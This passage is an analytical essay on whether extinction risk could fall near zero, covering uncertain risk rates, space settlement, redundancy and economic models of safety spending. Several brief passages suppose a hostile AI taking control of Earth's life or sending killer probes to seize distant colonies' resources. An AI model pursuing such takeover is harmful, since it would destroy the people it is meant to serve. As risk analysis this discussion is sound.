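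Real estimates show the effect on a smaller scale. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers what follows if both views seem equally credible. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000 at Stern's rate and 37% at a tenth of that rate. The average is 18%, so 50% credence in the lower rate is enough to give about half the survival chance that rate implies. Averaging the two rates first, to 0.055% per year, would give a survival chance of only 0.4%.

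### Two ways of averaging an uncertain interest rate

Weitzman assumed in his proof that discount factors are the right thing to average, and he gave only an informal reason. The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that an equally natural procedure leads to the opposite answer. Economists call this conflict the Gollier–Weitzman puzzle.

A hypothetical project costs $10 today and pays $1,000 in 200 years. The return on capital will be either 1% or 5% a year forever, with equal probability. Weitzman's method converts the payoff into today's money at each rate and averages the results. The payoff is worth about $135 at 1% and about five cents at 5%, or $68 on average, so the project is well worth its $10.

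Gollier's method converts the cost into its value 200 years from now. The $10, invested elsewhere, would grow to about $74 at 1% and about $220,000 at 5%. The average is about $110,000, so a payoff of $1,000 looks far too small to justify the cost. The effective discount rate is about 1.3% on the first method and 4.7% on Gollier's. As the horizon lengthens, the first falls towards the lowest possible rate and Gollier's rises towards the highest.

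*How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman 2009) resolved the conflict by weighting each dollar by how much it adds to the well-being of the people who receive it. If capital earns 5% for 200 years, those people will be very rich, and another $220,000 will do them comparatively little good. Gollier's original average gave that money full weight. With the new weighting, and if people plan their spending as well as they can, the two methods give the same discount rate, which declines over time towards the lowest possible rate.

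Weitzman's original formula is exactly right in one standard case, where an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. In the example, the properly weighted future value of the $10 is then about $148. Both methods now accept the project, because $148 is far less than $1,000.

Economists still disagree about why Weitzman's conclusion holds and under exactly what conditions, but most accept something like it. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that Britain and France have adopted discount rates that decline with time.

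A participant in the forum discussion raised the puzzle as a qualification to Shulman's use of Weitzman. It is a good qualification to a claim about interest rates, but it doesn't weaken the claim about survival. To find the chance that civilisation lasts 100 centuries, we multiply the probability of each possible world by the chance of lasting that long in that world, then add the results. The rules of probability allow no other way of averaging, so Weitzman's result is better justified for extinction risk than for interest rates, the setting he wrote it for.

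### One lasting rate, or a new one every century

The result depends on what kind of uncertainty people have about the risk. In the two-world example, civilisation faces the same unknown rate in every century. Suppose instead that each century's rate is drawn independently, with a 99% probability of 20% and a 1% probability of one in a million. The risk in the first century is still 19.8%, but surviving it gives no evidence about the next century's rate, so the risk stays at 19.8%. Civilisation's chance of lasting 100 centuries drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4 billion, and its expected survival time drops from 10,000 centuries to about four.

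A risk rate that usually persists is not enough either. If each century brings a 1% chance of a new draw of the risk rate, a spell of low risk lasts 100 centuries on average, but the expected length of the future at the start is still only about five centuries. For a very long future, the low rate has to persist for about as long as that future.

Weitzman acknowledged this, writing that if low interest rates could persist for a very long time, but not for ever, his result would hold for "far-distant" centuries and fail for "far-far-distant" millennia. He also argued, crediting the economist Andrew Metrick, that some lasting uncertainty is nearly always present. Even if a rate keeps returning to its long-run average, nobody knows exactly what that average is, and this uncertainty remains as the rate fluctuates.

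The same goes for the essay's fluctuating extinction risk, since its long-run level is also uncertain. This only partly defends Shulman, because the argument implies a very long future only if the possible levels include a very low one.

Historical data may not be enough to tell which kind of uncertainty applies. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how quickly the effective rate should fall. It compared a model in which rates wander without returning to any fixed level with one in which they do return, but the data could not distinguish between them. The evidence on extinction is worse, because a civilisation has no past extinctions of its own to study.

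Some dangers clearly involve lasting uncertainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism* separates risks that accumulate with exposure, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from risks that civilisation runs once, during a transition. It gives artificial superintelligence as a possible example of the second kind, but adds that some risk might persist after the transition. It also cites Talbot Page's point that a suspected danger may turn out not to exist, in which case there is "only one 'trial'". For example, if a feared type of machine is impossible to build, it is impossible in every century.

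New inventions are harder to classify. If each century's discoveries are dangerous or harmless more or less independently of earlier ones, civilisation faces a new risk every century and will eventually fail to survive one, even if its chance of surviving each is very good. But the danger may instead depend on a general fact about technology that nobody knows yet, such as whether defence tends to become easier than attack once people understand a field well. That fact would hold in every century, so a modest credence in the favourable answer would be enough to make the expected future long.

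Shulman and the essay disagree largely about which of these descriptions is closer to the truth. The essay describes a steady supply of new threats, which resembles a fresh draw each century. Shulman's argument works only if there is a good chance that the draws stop, or that nearly all the later ones are harmless for the same lasting reason.

### The chance that someone switches the world off

In the discussion under his comment, Shulman called simulation shutdown a hole in the argument for a safe state. His one-in-a-million figure leaves out this possibility. He also called it a good reason not to say that the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present.

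Another participant answered that everything depends on how one models the risk. In one model, there is a 1/n chance that such a danger exists at all. If it does, the risk of shutdown is 1/m per year, and if it doesn't, the risk is zero for ever. In another model, there is definitely a risk of 1/(mn) per year. Both models give the same risk in the first year, but very different risks over the long run.

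Suppose n is 10, m is 1,000, and civilisation would otherwise last 100 million years, as in Shulman's safe state. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the expected length is about 90 million years, because the danger removes nearly all of the future in only one case out of ten. If there is definitely a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected length is about 10,000 years.

The participant wrote that the first model would decrease the value of the future "n-fold", but the loss is only about a tenth when n is 10. A tenfold loss would require one chance in ten that the danger does *not* exist. The correction sharpens the contrast, because doubt about whether a hazard is real reduces the future's value very little compared with a small hazard that is certain to be present every year.

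The risk of shutdown might not be steady over time. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* examines the possibility that experiments to test whether we are in a simulation, or technologies for building our own simulations, would cause the simulators to end our universe. The danger would then depend on what people did and might be concentrated in one or two major events, so a yearly rate would describe it poorly.

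### When the average is infinite

Ord spreads credence evenly over every constant risk r from 0 to 100% per century, which makes the expected length of civilisation's future infinite. The chance of surviving T centuries is the average of (1 − r)^T over all values of r, which is 1/(T + 1). The expected length in centuries is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

Climate economics has a close parallel. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that the expected discounted harm from warming can approach infinity if the uncertain discount rate has even an infinitesimal probability of being close to zero. The cause is similar in both cases. As the rate approaches zero, the total grows faster than the probability shrinks.

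A physical limit on how long civilisations can last makes the average finite. If every civilisation ends within a billion years, the even spread gives an expected length of about 16 centuries. Extending the limit to a trillion years raises this only to 23 centuries. The even spread is very pessimistic about safety, even though it looks neutral, because it gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is below one in a million per century.

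Spreading credence evenly over orders of magnitude gives a very different expected length, about 72,000 centuries. The risk is then as likely to lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 10 and certainty, and likewise for each tenfold step in between. Neither spread rests on evidence about the world, so we can't tell from ignorance alone whether the expected future is short or long.

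The formula for p has the same weakness when the residual risk is zero. Any credence above zero, even one in a trillion, then produces an infinite expected length, so a 1% credence appears to be as good as certainty. The credences differ again if there is a physical limit on how long civilisation can last. If that limit is a billion years, a 1% chance of perfect safety adds 10 million years to the expected length, and a one-in-a-trillion chance adds less than nine hours.

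## Whether technology and space settlement could bring risk near zero

Shulman gives seven reasons to expect the risk of extinction to approach zero within a few centuries. Two, aligned AI and treaties that machines would enforce, are about controlling what people do. The other five are physical protections: immunity to natural disasters, defences against biological threats, safety from nuclear winter, supply chains that can regrow, and settlements in space. He gives each reason one sentence and doesn't quantify any of them.

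### Safeguards on Earth

Natural disasters are the easiest of these hazards to deal with, and they matter least. Telescopes can find a large asteroid decades before it arrives, and a small push that early makes it miss. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković puts the risk of extinction by asteroid at about 1 in 100 million per year and notes that the largest volcanic eruptions are about twice as likely. He concludes that without extensive space technology, humanity can survive for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will stay habitable. But even if both hazards always caused extinction, his figures would give civilisation an expected 33 million years before either occurred.

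Defence against asteroids might also do more harm than good. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord, among others, thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a mistake. Miners and armies would use the same technology, and they are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

Biological threats matter far more, because many people who think the total risk is high, including Ord, attribute much of it to engineered pathogens. Shulman proposes cheap detection everywhere, plus barriers and sterilisation. Testing air and sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could reveal an outbreak early. Masks and filtered air keep a germ from reaching new hosts, and ultraviolet light can kill it on the way. Unlike vaccines, these measures work against pathogens nobody has seen before, which partly answers the worry that new threats will keep appearing. They do less against an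 agent that spreads silently before anyone puts on a mask, or one that attacks crops. Ćirković points out that few pathogens harm only one species, and that some infect both plants and animals.

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight, and harvests would fail even in neutral countries. Shulman claims only that advanced technology would protect these countries. They would need large food stores, or food that grows without sunlight, and enough energy to keep people warm. Ćirković cites work by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and colleagues on refuges and the global food supply, and accepts that such measures could prolong humanity's time on Earth. The same stores would help if a huge eruption or an asteroid impact darkened the sky. But they would not prevent the war or protect a neutral country from the weapons themselves.

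Small supply chains make a collapse less likely to be permanent, though they don't remove any hazard. An advanced computer chip today depends on machines and materials from many countries, so the survivors of a catastrophe in one region could not simply resume production. If cheap machines could make most things from local materials and stored designs, one surviving town might be enough to restart an industry. Better odds of recovery matter a great deal to a civilisation that keeps falling out of its safe state. But a town able to make almost anything can also make weapons, so this safeguard adds to one of the pressures that keep risk up, the falling barriers to dangerous capabilities.

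### The arithmetic of many settlements

All of these defences would operate on one planet. Sagan thought that every civilisation had to become spacefaring to survive, and Ćirković argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several. Space settlement is the only remedy for some hazards. If an old neutron star were on course for the solar system, only people living outside it would survive.

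Suppose that civilisation has k settlements, that each dies out in a given century with probability q, and that a shared cause destroys all of them together with probability c. If the separate losses are independent, the total risk per century is

c + (1 − c)q^k.

The table gives this risk when q is 10%.

| Shared risk per century (c) | 1 settlement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
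| 1 in a million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.101% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.001% | 1% |

If no single cause could destroy them all, ten rather fragile settlements would be very unlikely to all be lost. If there were a 0.1% risk of such a shared cause, the total risk would be about 0.1%, and another thousand settlements would leave it there because they don't reduce the shared risk. To get from a present risk of 1 in 6 to Shulman's residual risk of 1 in a million, civilisation would have to eliminate, or confine to individual settlements, all but about 1 part in 170,000 of the present risk.

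The formula also assumes that survivors refound every lost settlement before the next century begins. If nobody does, then even if no shared cause destroys several settlements at once, a single settlement lasts an expected nine centuries, a group of ten about 27, and a group of a million about 136.

The outlook is much better if settlements multiply faster than they die out. Suppose each lasts 1,000 years on average and founds a new one every 500 years on average. The chance that a group that starts with ten settlements ever dies out is then (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. That would meet Ord's demand for low total risk, provided that nothing can strike every settlement at once.

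### Whether settlement would come soon enough

Thorstad objects that settlement mainly protects against the smaller risks. On Ord's figures, natural hazards make up a tiny part of the total risk, and climate change adds only 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If settlement eliminated both of these risks and no others, civilisation's expected lifespan would rise by about four years, assuming constant risk.

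Most of the remaining risk comes from engineered pathogens and AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine able to take control of all life on Earth. He also thinks that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet. He accepts that distances of many light years might protect our remote descendants, because they would have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from another system. But he thinks this protection is many millennia away, and at a risk of 20% per century, civilisation has only about a 1% chance of lasting two millennia.

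*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much shorter timescale. The first missions to other stars could carry only the information and machinery to grow a new civilisation, without living people, and they could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. They would have to travel at nearly the speed of light, since the tenth-nearest system is about ten light years away. The decade also excludes the time needed to develop the spacecraft and, after arrival, to grow a self-sufficient society.

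Thorstad's estimate of millennia is therefore a forecast about technology, and someone who expects AI to speed up progress enormously can reject it. Their case for safety in space then depends on AI going well, a possibility Thorstad set aside in his paper.

Settlements within the solar system could come sooner, but the early ones would not be independent. According to *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025), human survival on Mars would depend on technological support from Earth. Anything that ruined Earth would then cause the settlements to fail too. If the risk to Earth were 20% per century, the risk to civilisation as a whole would be at least 20%, however many dependent settlements there were.

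A commenter on Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), a reply to Thorstad, argued that a colony could help without being fully independent, since it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic on Earth and then send people back. That seems right, although a well-stocked refuge on Earth might do the same.

### Whether settlement would lead to war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that spreading into space would create new dangers. Deudney, whom Rendall quotes, compares a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands "with hydrogen bombs". Torres expects the settlers' descendants to become many species, with their own cultures and politics, living in constant fear of one another.

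Rendall replies that distance would give the targets time to prepare and give both sides less to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, he suggests, because they hardly interact. Ćirković adds that plundering another star system would not be worthwhile, because a desperate defender could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take, and billions of other stars would be available. This is a good reason to think wars over resources are unlikely, but a weaker one to rule out attacks meant to destroy a rival out of ideology or fear.

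Whether an attack succeeds seems to depend mostly on distance. Wiblin's *war in space* describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy. A laser gives no warning, but an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course at random. A projectile can steer towards its target, but at 90% of the speed of light it gives the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender can make it miss with a slight push. An invasion fleet has to slow down, which makes it visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would be extremely unlikely to destroy a prepared defender spread across billions of moving habitats.

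Much of this advantage disappears between neighbouring stars. A defender would have less than seven months' warning of the same projectile if it were launched from five light years away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still says that defenders of star systems have the upper hand, and that the first settlers might therefore keep those systems indefinitely.

Within one solar system, the attacker may have the advantage. In an earlier essay, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), Millidge argued that any independent spacefaring power could fairly easily send an asteroid at a planet, so the planets would be dead early in a war. He thought small, mobile habitats would be much safer. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, likewise argues that conflict in space favours whoever seizes the initiative, though deterrence and arms control can reduce the temptation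 to strike first. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell is more hopeful. Nautilus reports that he thinks habitats might be so fragile that mutual deterrence would keep the peace between planets.

A more pessimistic idea, the "dark forest", holds that civilisations must hide or strike first because any other civilisation might destroy them. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) reviews models of this kind, including one by Navarro and Pereau in which "a world-killer will always emerge". In two of their games, however, the modellers set destruction as the payoff for exposure, so these games cannot show that a real attack across interstellar distances would succeed.

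If distance between settlements is what protects civilisation, the most dangerous period would come early, when people have several settlements and can redirect asteroids but still live close together. For example, if settlement doubled a risk of 20% per century for two centuries before the distances became protective, civilisation's chance of surviving those two centuries would fall from 64% to 36%. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns, however, that separated societies would drift apart in ideology and technology, and that the risk of conflict would grow with time and with the number of separations. It adds that we can predict the astronomical events that spreading out guards against, but not how civilisations will develop in the long term.

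### What could destroy every settlement

Ord, as quoted by Rendall, says that the risks of disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated between planets, while those of hostile AI and vacuum decay are almost completely correlated. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state. The change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

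An engineered pathogen can spread between planets only in people or cargo. A voyage of months works as a quarantine against a fast-acting disease, but not against one designed to stay dormant for years.

A hostile AI might arrive as a message, but Rendall points out that somebody has to receive it. Some settlers would have left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off contact on purpose. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would need to survive this way. A participant called titotal replies that an AI could send killer probes, which are much easier to send than colonists. Rendall doubts that it would have a motive to hunt down isolated settlers. Titotal answers that an AI that wanted all of Earth's resources could want a Pluto colony's resources for the same reason.

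Isolated settlements also cannot replace lost neighbours, so each would need a risk far below 10% per century for the group to last. Settlements in contact can replace them, but pathogens, hostile software and armies can travel the same routes.

The shared risk might grow with the number of settlements. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that any one of many independent societies might create something that ends civilisation across the galaxy. Examples include self-replicating machines, vacuum decay and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Suppose each settlement has a 1 in a million chance per century of doing this, and that q is still 10%. The total risk is then lowest with six settlements, at about 7 in a million. It rises to 0.1% with 1,000 settlements and 63% with a million.

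This argument requires such a catastrophe to be physically possible. One person who replied to the post argues that a hazard could operate on a galactic scale only if our present understanding of physics is wrong. Ćirković calls the instability of the vacuum pure speculation. He also calculates that scattering the stars of our galaxy would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release. As with simulation shutdown, if we have a fair credence that vacuum decay can't happen, a good part of the expected future remains. Self-replicating machines are more worrying, because they need no new physics and people could go on building them.

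Another reply is that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put part of civilisation beyond the reach of any single disaster. But in a static universe, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch anything slower. The probes would therefore escape only if the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach, which would take a very long time for probes that start close together.

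### The analogy with reliable computers

In December 2020, AGB asked on the EA Forum, in *AGB's Quick takes*, for the best arguments that extinction risk will eventually fall to extremely low levels. AGB supposed that civilisation has a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, then a 50% chance of lasting the next 20,000, then the next 40,000, and so on. Under that assumption, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.001%. AGB added that to expect more than a billion years, we need a plausible future in which the risk falls below 1 in a billion per year.

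Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in January 2021 with the analogy of building a computer that carries out trillions of operations without an error that corrupts the result. As he understood it, people seriously debated whether this was possible in the early twentieth century. A single error can spread through a calculation, a bigger machine has more parts that can fail, and the parts that correct errors can fail too. Someone who looked only at the error rates of existing machines might have concluded that reliable computers were impossible. Christiano thought it would have been unwise to be confident of this without a specific reason to expect failure, because many designs were possible and people were trying to find one that worked.

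Redundancy can make a system more reliable than its parts. If a part fails once in 1,000 operations, three copies deciding by majority vote give a wrong answer about 3 times in a million. If three such groups then vote in the same way, the result is wrong about 3 times in 100 billion. These figures hold only if the voting never fails and the copies fail independently. Three computers running the same faulty program will agree on the same wrong answer, and a shared cause can likewise make any number of settlements fail together.

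The analogy is a good answer to the common argument that civilisation can't survive a billion years because there are so many chances for disaster in that time. A long calculation also contains a great many chances for error, but engineers made errors rare enough for it to work. Christiano also mentions life, which has kept going for billions of years.

The comparison with computers is much weaker as evidence that people will succeed. A computer can run a trillion operations within minutes, and when one fails, its designers can study the fault and build another. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the design and try again. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in a million per century, we would need about three million centuries without a disaster. People can test masks, food stores and shelters separately, but not how a whole civilisation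 behaves over a million years. A terrorist or a hostile AI would also look for ways around the safeguards, which faulty computer components don't do.

Christiano thought the main questions were whether a very stable civilisation is possible and whether people will try to build one. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving a billion years even if it never left Earth. AGB found the comparison with the history of life the part of the exchange most likely to change their mind. But AGB remained much more cynical about whether people would keep trying for that long, given how little was being done about climate change.

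## Whether richer societies would buy enough safety

AGB doubts whether people would keep trying to stay safe. One possible answer from economists is that people will pay more for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption then matters less to them, and an extra year of life matters more because their lives are better. A society that grows richer should therefore spend a growing share of its income on survival. If dangerous technology arrives before society is rich enough to control it, risk rises and then falls, in an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve.

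The idea comes from research on pollution. The economist Nancy Stokey showed in 1998 that pollution will rise and then fall as incomes grow if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough. The record since then is mixed. According to *High risk, low reward*, most people concede that this effect is too slow to prevent irresponsible environmental damage, though it may be enough to prevent warming of 10 to 20°C, which could threaten human survival.

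### Aschenbrenner's two sectors

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential catastrophe in a draft that he circulated in 2019 and issued as a working paper in 2020. In Aschenbrenner's model, one sector makes consumer goods and the other makes safety, which includes laboratory containment, pollution control and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Each sector has workers, who produce its output, and scientists, who make the workers more productive. If C is total consumption and H is total safety output, the risk of catastrophe at any moment is

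risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β).

A 1% rise in consumption raises the risk by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. The formula uses total rather than per-person amounts because the chance that an engineered germ escapes depends on how much hazardous work is done worldwide.

If society always spends the same share of its resources on safety, C and H grow at the same rate. Growth by itself then drives the risk towards zero if ε is smaller than β, but raises it without limit if ε is larger.

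Aschenbrenner suspects that ε is larger. Over the past century, world output and the risk from technology both grew many times over, although the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. This is a rough inference, because he could find no good data on that spending. If he is right, the share spent on safety has to keep rising.

How fast people want safety spending to rise as they get richer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, about a third as much if γ is 1.5, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. In Aschenbrenner's example, a person consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. If γ is 1.5 and their consumption quadruples, the value they place on a year of life rises tenfold to $800,000, which is ten times their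 annual consumption instead of four. If γ is below 1, that multiple levels off as they get richer.

Under the best spending plan, society keeps moving people into safety work until, in the long run, risk falls as fast as this multiple rises. If the multiple stops rising, the pressure to reduce risk stops rising too.

There is also a limit to what spending can achieve. In the long run, each 1% of population growth raises output per person by w%, because a larger population includes more scientists. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety, consumption per person stays fixed, and the population grows by 1% a year. Total consumption then rises by 1% a year, which raises risk by ε%. Safety output rises by (1 + w)%, which lowers risk by β(1 + w)%. Risk can fall only if ε is less than β(1 + w).

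That gives three cases:

- If ε is less than β, total risk over all time is finite, and civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever, whatever γ is.
- If ε is at least β but less than β(1 + w), the same holds only if γ is greater than 1.
- If ε is β(1 + w) or more, catastrophe is certain eventually. Steadily shrinking consumption could hold the risk down, but life would in the end become too miserable to be worth preserving.

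The planner in this model discounts the future and gives no weight to population growth, so the result holds even if people don't care about distant generations.

### One set of numbers on each side

For a simulation, Aschenbrenner chose γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 and population growth of 1% a year. If w is 0.5, ε is below the limit β(1 + w) = 0.45, so civilisation can survive. Raising ε alone to 0.5 would doom it. Even with nearly everyone working on safety and consumption per person frozen, the annual risk would then grow by 0.05% of its current level each year. If that risk began at 0.1%, civilisation would last about seven more centuries on average.

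The next table shows what the long-run growth rates imply for each value of ε, if risk is 0.1% a year today and starts falling at once.

| w | ε = 0.4: risk halves every | Chance of lasting for ever | ε = 0.5: risk halves every | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 years | 3% | never | 0 |
| 1 | 620 years | 41% | 1,400 years | 14% |
| 2 | 250 years | 70% | 350 years | 61% |

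These chances are probably too high, because risk in the model can keep rising for centuries before it falls. They also assume a lower starting risk than many pessimists accept. If the starting risk is 20% per century, the 41% in the table drops to 13%.

The evidence on γ mostly favours values above 1. For w, Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2, and notes that recent research on how hard new ideas are to find points to the lower end. With w that low, fairly ordinary values of ε and β imply that civilisation is doomed, a possibility he calls surprisingly plausible. So his reading of the evidence gives no strong reason to expect civilisation to survive.

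The table also assumes that the population grows by 1% a year for ever. Every long-run rate in the model is proportional to population growth, so if growth were 0.1% a year, the 620 years would become 6,200 and the 41% chance would become about 1 in 8,000.

### Whether faster growth helps

The later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner takes technological growth as given, so it avoids this reliance on population. It also makes risk depend directly on the level of technology. In its simplest version, each level carries its own annual risk, and civilisation passes through the levels in a fixed order. Suppose the risk during one stretch of development is 0.1% a year. That stretch adds 0.1 to cumulative risk if it takes 100 years, but only 0.05 if it takes 50.

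Faster progress across the board therefore lowers cumulative risk if the total would otherwise be finite. If it would be infinite, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Annual risk may well rise during the acceleration, so people living through it could easily think, mistakenly, that it was making long-term survival less likely.

This simple version gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. For that, the paper brings back the choice between consumption and safety. If A is the most that people could consume and x is the share they actually consume, then

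risk = constant × A^a × x^b,

where b is greater than 1 and greater than a, and a is positive. New technology is always more dangerous if people change nothing else, but they can reduce the danger by giving up consumption, whether through bans or through spending on things like pandemic detection. Early on, people are poor and give up little, so risk rises. Later they give up more. Working through the planner's choice shows that risk eventually falls exponentially if γ is above 1.

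With a = 1, b = 2, γ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year, risk falls by about a third each century in the long run. If risk started at 0.1% a year and fell at that rate, civilisation would have a 78% chance of lasting for ever. But three centuries along that path, the share of what people could afford that they actually consumed would have fallen by 97%, though they would be 11 times as rich as at the start. In the model, people make this sacrifice readily because they already have so much, but no society has ever done anything like it.

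Faster growth helps more in this version, because people become rich enough to want safety sooner and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to protect it now. However, this result assumes that everything speeds up together. In the earlier example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, where safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, speeding up dangerous technology alone can turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. Some people want to slow AI down for a similar reason. They argue that a safe system takes longer to build than an unsafe one.

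Some dangers also come from the act of discovery. A virus might escape during an experiment, for example, but pose no threat once the experiment is over. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them sooner doesn't change the total risk, but it raises the total if running many at once makes each one more dangerous.

The latest version, dated 23 December 2025, combines these effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, goes too far in taking this to mean that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. Suppose that at today's pace, the next stretch of development would add 0.1 to cumulative risk through the time it takes and 0.4 through its experiments. Suppose also that the danger per year from experiments rises with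 the square of the pace. At half the pace, development would take twice as long but its experiments would be a quarter as dangerous per year, so each part would be 0.2 and the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The safest pace in this example is half the present one.

The disagreement then depends on how much of the present danger comes from things that already exist. Aschenbrenner had posted his first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the EA Forum (leopold 2019), where a reader called riceissa took Ord's figures, removed the risks that need further invention, and estimated that halting growth would cut the risk over the next century from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technology Ord expects later this century. If the current rate of risk is, say, 1% per century, a halt might lower it only to 0.8%.

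A permanent halt at a risk of 0.8% per century would give civilisation an expected 124 centuries, compared with four at a constant 20%. But the halt would close off any safe state that needs better technology. Judged by expected length alone, carrying on would still be better if it gave more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching Shulman's safe state.

### How much danger the rich would accept

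The economist Charles Jones had already studied the same trade-off in 2016, for technologies that could save individual lives. In his model, as people grow richer, they may choose slower consumption growth in return for longer lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and says such models seem consistent with the data. Jones also considered a "Russian roulette" version, in which each new technology might cause a catastrophe.

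His 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring. A simplified version of the choice shows why γ matters so much. Suppose a person who values a year of life at four times annual consumption can take a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once, or this person's consumption rises for the rest of their life. The table gives the highest risk of death at which the gamble is worth taking.

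| γ | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | any risk short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |

With γ above 1, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of value to a life, so there is a limit to the risk worth taking for it, and that limit falls as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, quadrupling a person's wealth before they face the gamble cuts the highest acceptable risk from 33% to 17%. The same effect bends Aschenbrenner's curve downwards.

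These figures are still alarming, because the person in the example counts only their own life. Jones found an exception, which Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* summarises. If AI could make people live longer, they might reasonably accept more risk. Someone offered twice as many years at the same level of consumption would accept up to a 50% risk of death, whatever γ is. Getting richer doesn't lower that figure, because the possible gain and the possible loss are both years of life. So a wealthy society that cared only about its own members might run a serious risk of extinction for longer lives, and the Kuznets argument doesn't rule this out.

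Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, suggests that even selfish people should pay a lot to reduce the danger. Someone with 40 years left, each worth four times annual consumption, would give up 16% of a year's consumption to remove a 0.1% risk of dying that year. If governments spend far less than this, a lack of wealth is probably not the reason.

### Thorstad's objections, and Shulman's

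Thorstad considers the Kuznets argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts it for four reasons, all of which concern Aschenbrenner's original model.

Thorstad first objects that consumption isn't what makes the world dangerous. It does drive climate change, but most pessimists worry more about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology. One participant in the forum discussion defended the original model, arguing that ideas do no harm until people make things with them. That is a fair defence for nuclear weapons but a weaker one for AI, since a single copy of a system might be enough to do the harm. The later paper doesn't need this defence, because it makes technology itself the source of risk and still finds a path on which risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, and on this objection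 they are right.

Thorstad's second objection is that safety technology can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. The later paper answers this only in part. It allows a technology to have both good and bad effects, and its planner could ban deflection research, but civilisation would then still face the small risk from asteroids. The objection is stronger for pathogen research, where the work that leads to a vaccine may also show how to make the disease worse. The model assumes that giving up more consumption always reduces risk further. If society ran out of safe ways to reduce risk, risk would stop falling, however rich people became.

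The other two objections are closely related. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it, but the models assume that the world as a whole spends the best possible amount. The later paper keeps that assumption and claims that growth reduces risk, but allows for exceptions where policy fails badly enough.

Suppose the world consists of countries that each have 5% of its people, and that each underspends on safety because it weighs only the harm to its own citizens. With the numbers used above for the later model, risk would be about 11 times as high at every date, but in the long run it would fall at the same rate. Civilisation's chance of lasting for ever would drop from 78% to about 6%. Because risk would still fall, selfishness between countries doesn't by itself refute the Kuznets argument, so long as each country buys safety in proportion to what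 it stands to lose.

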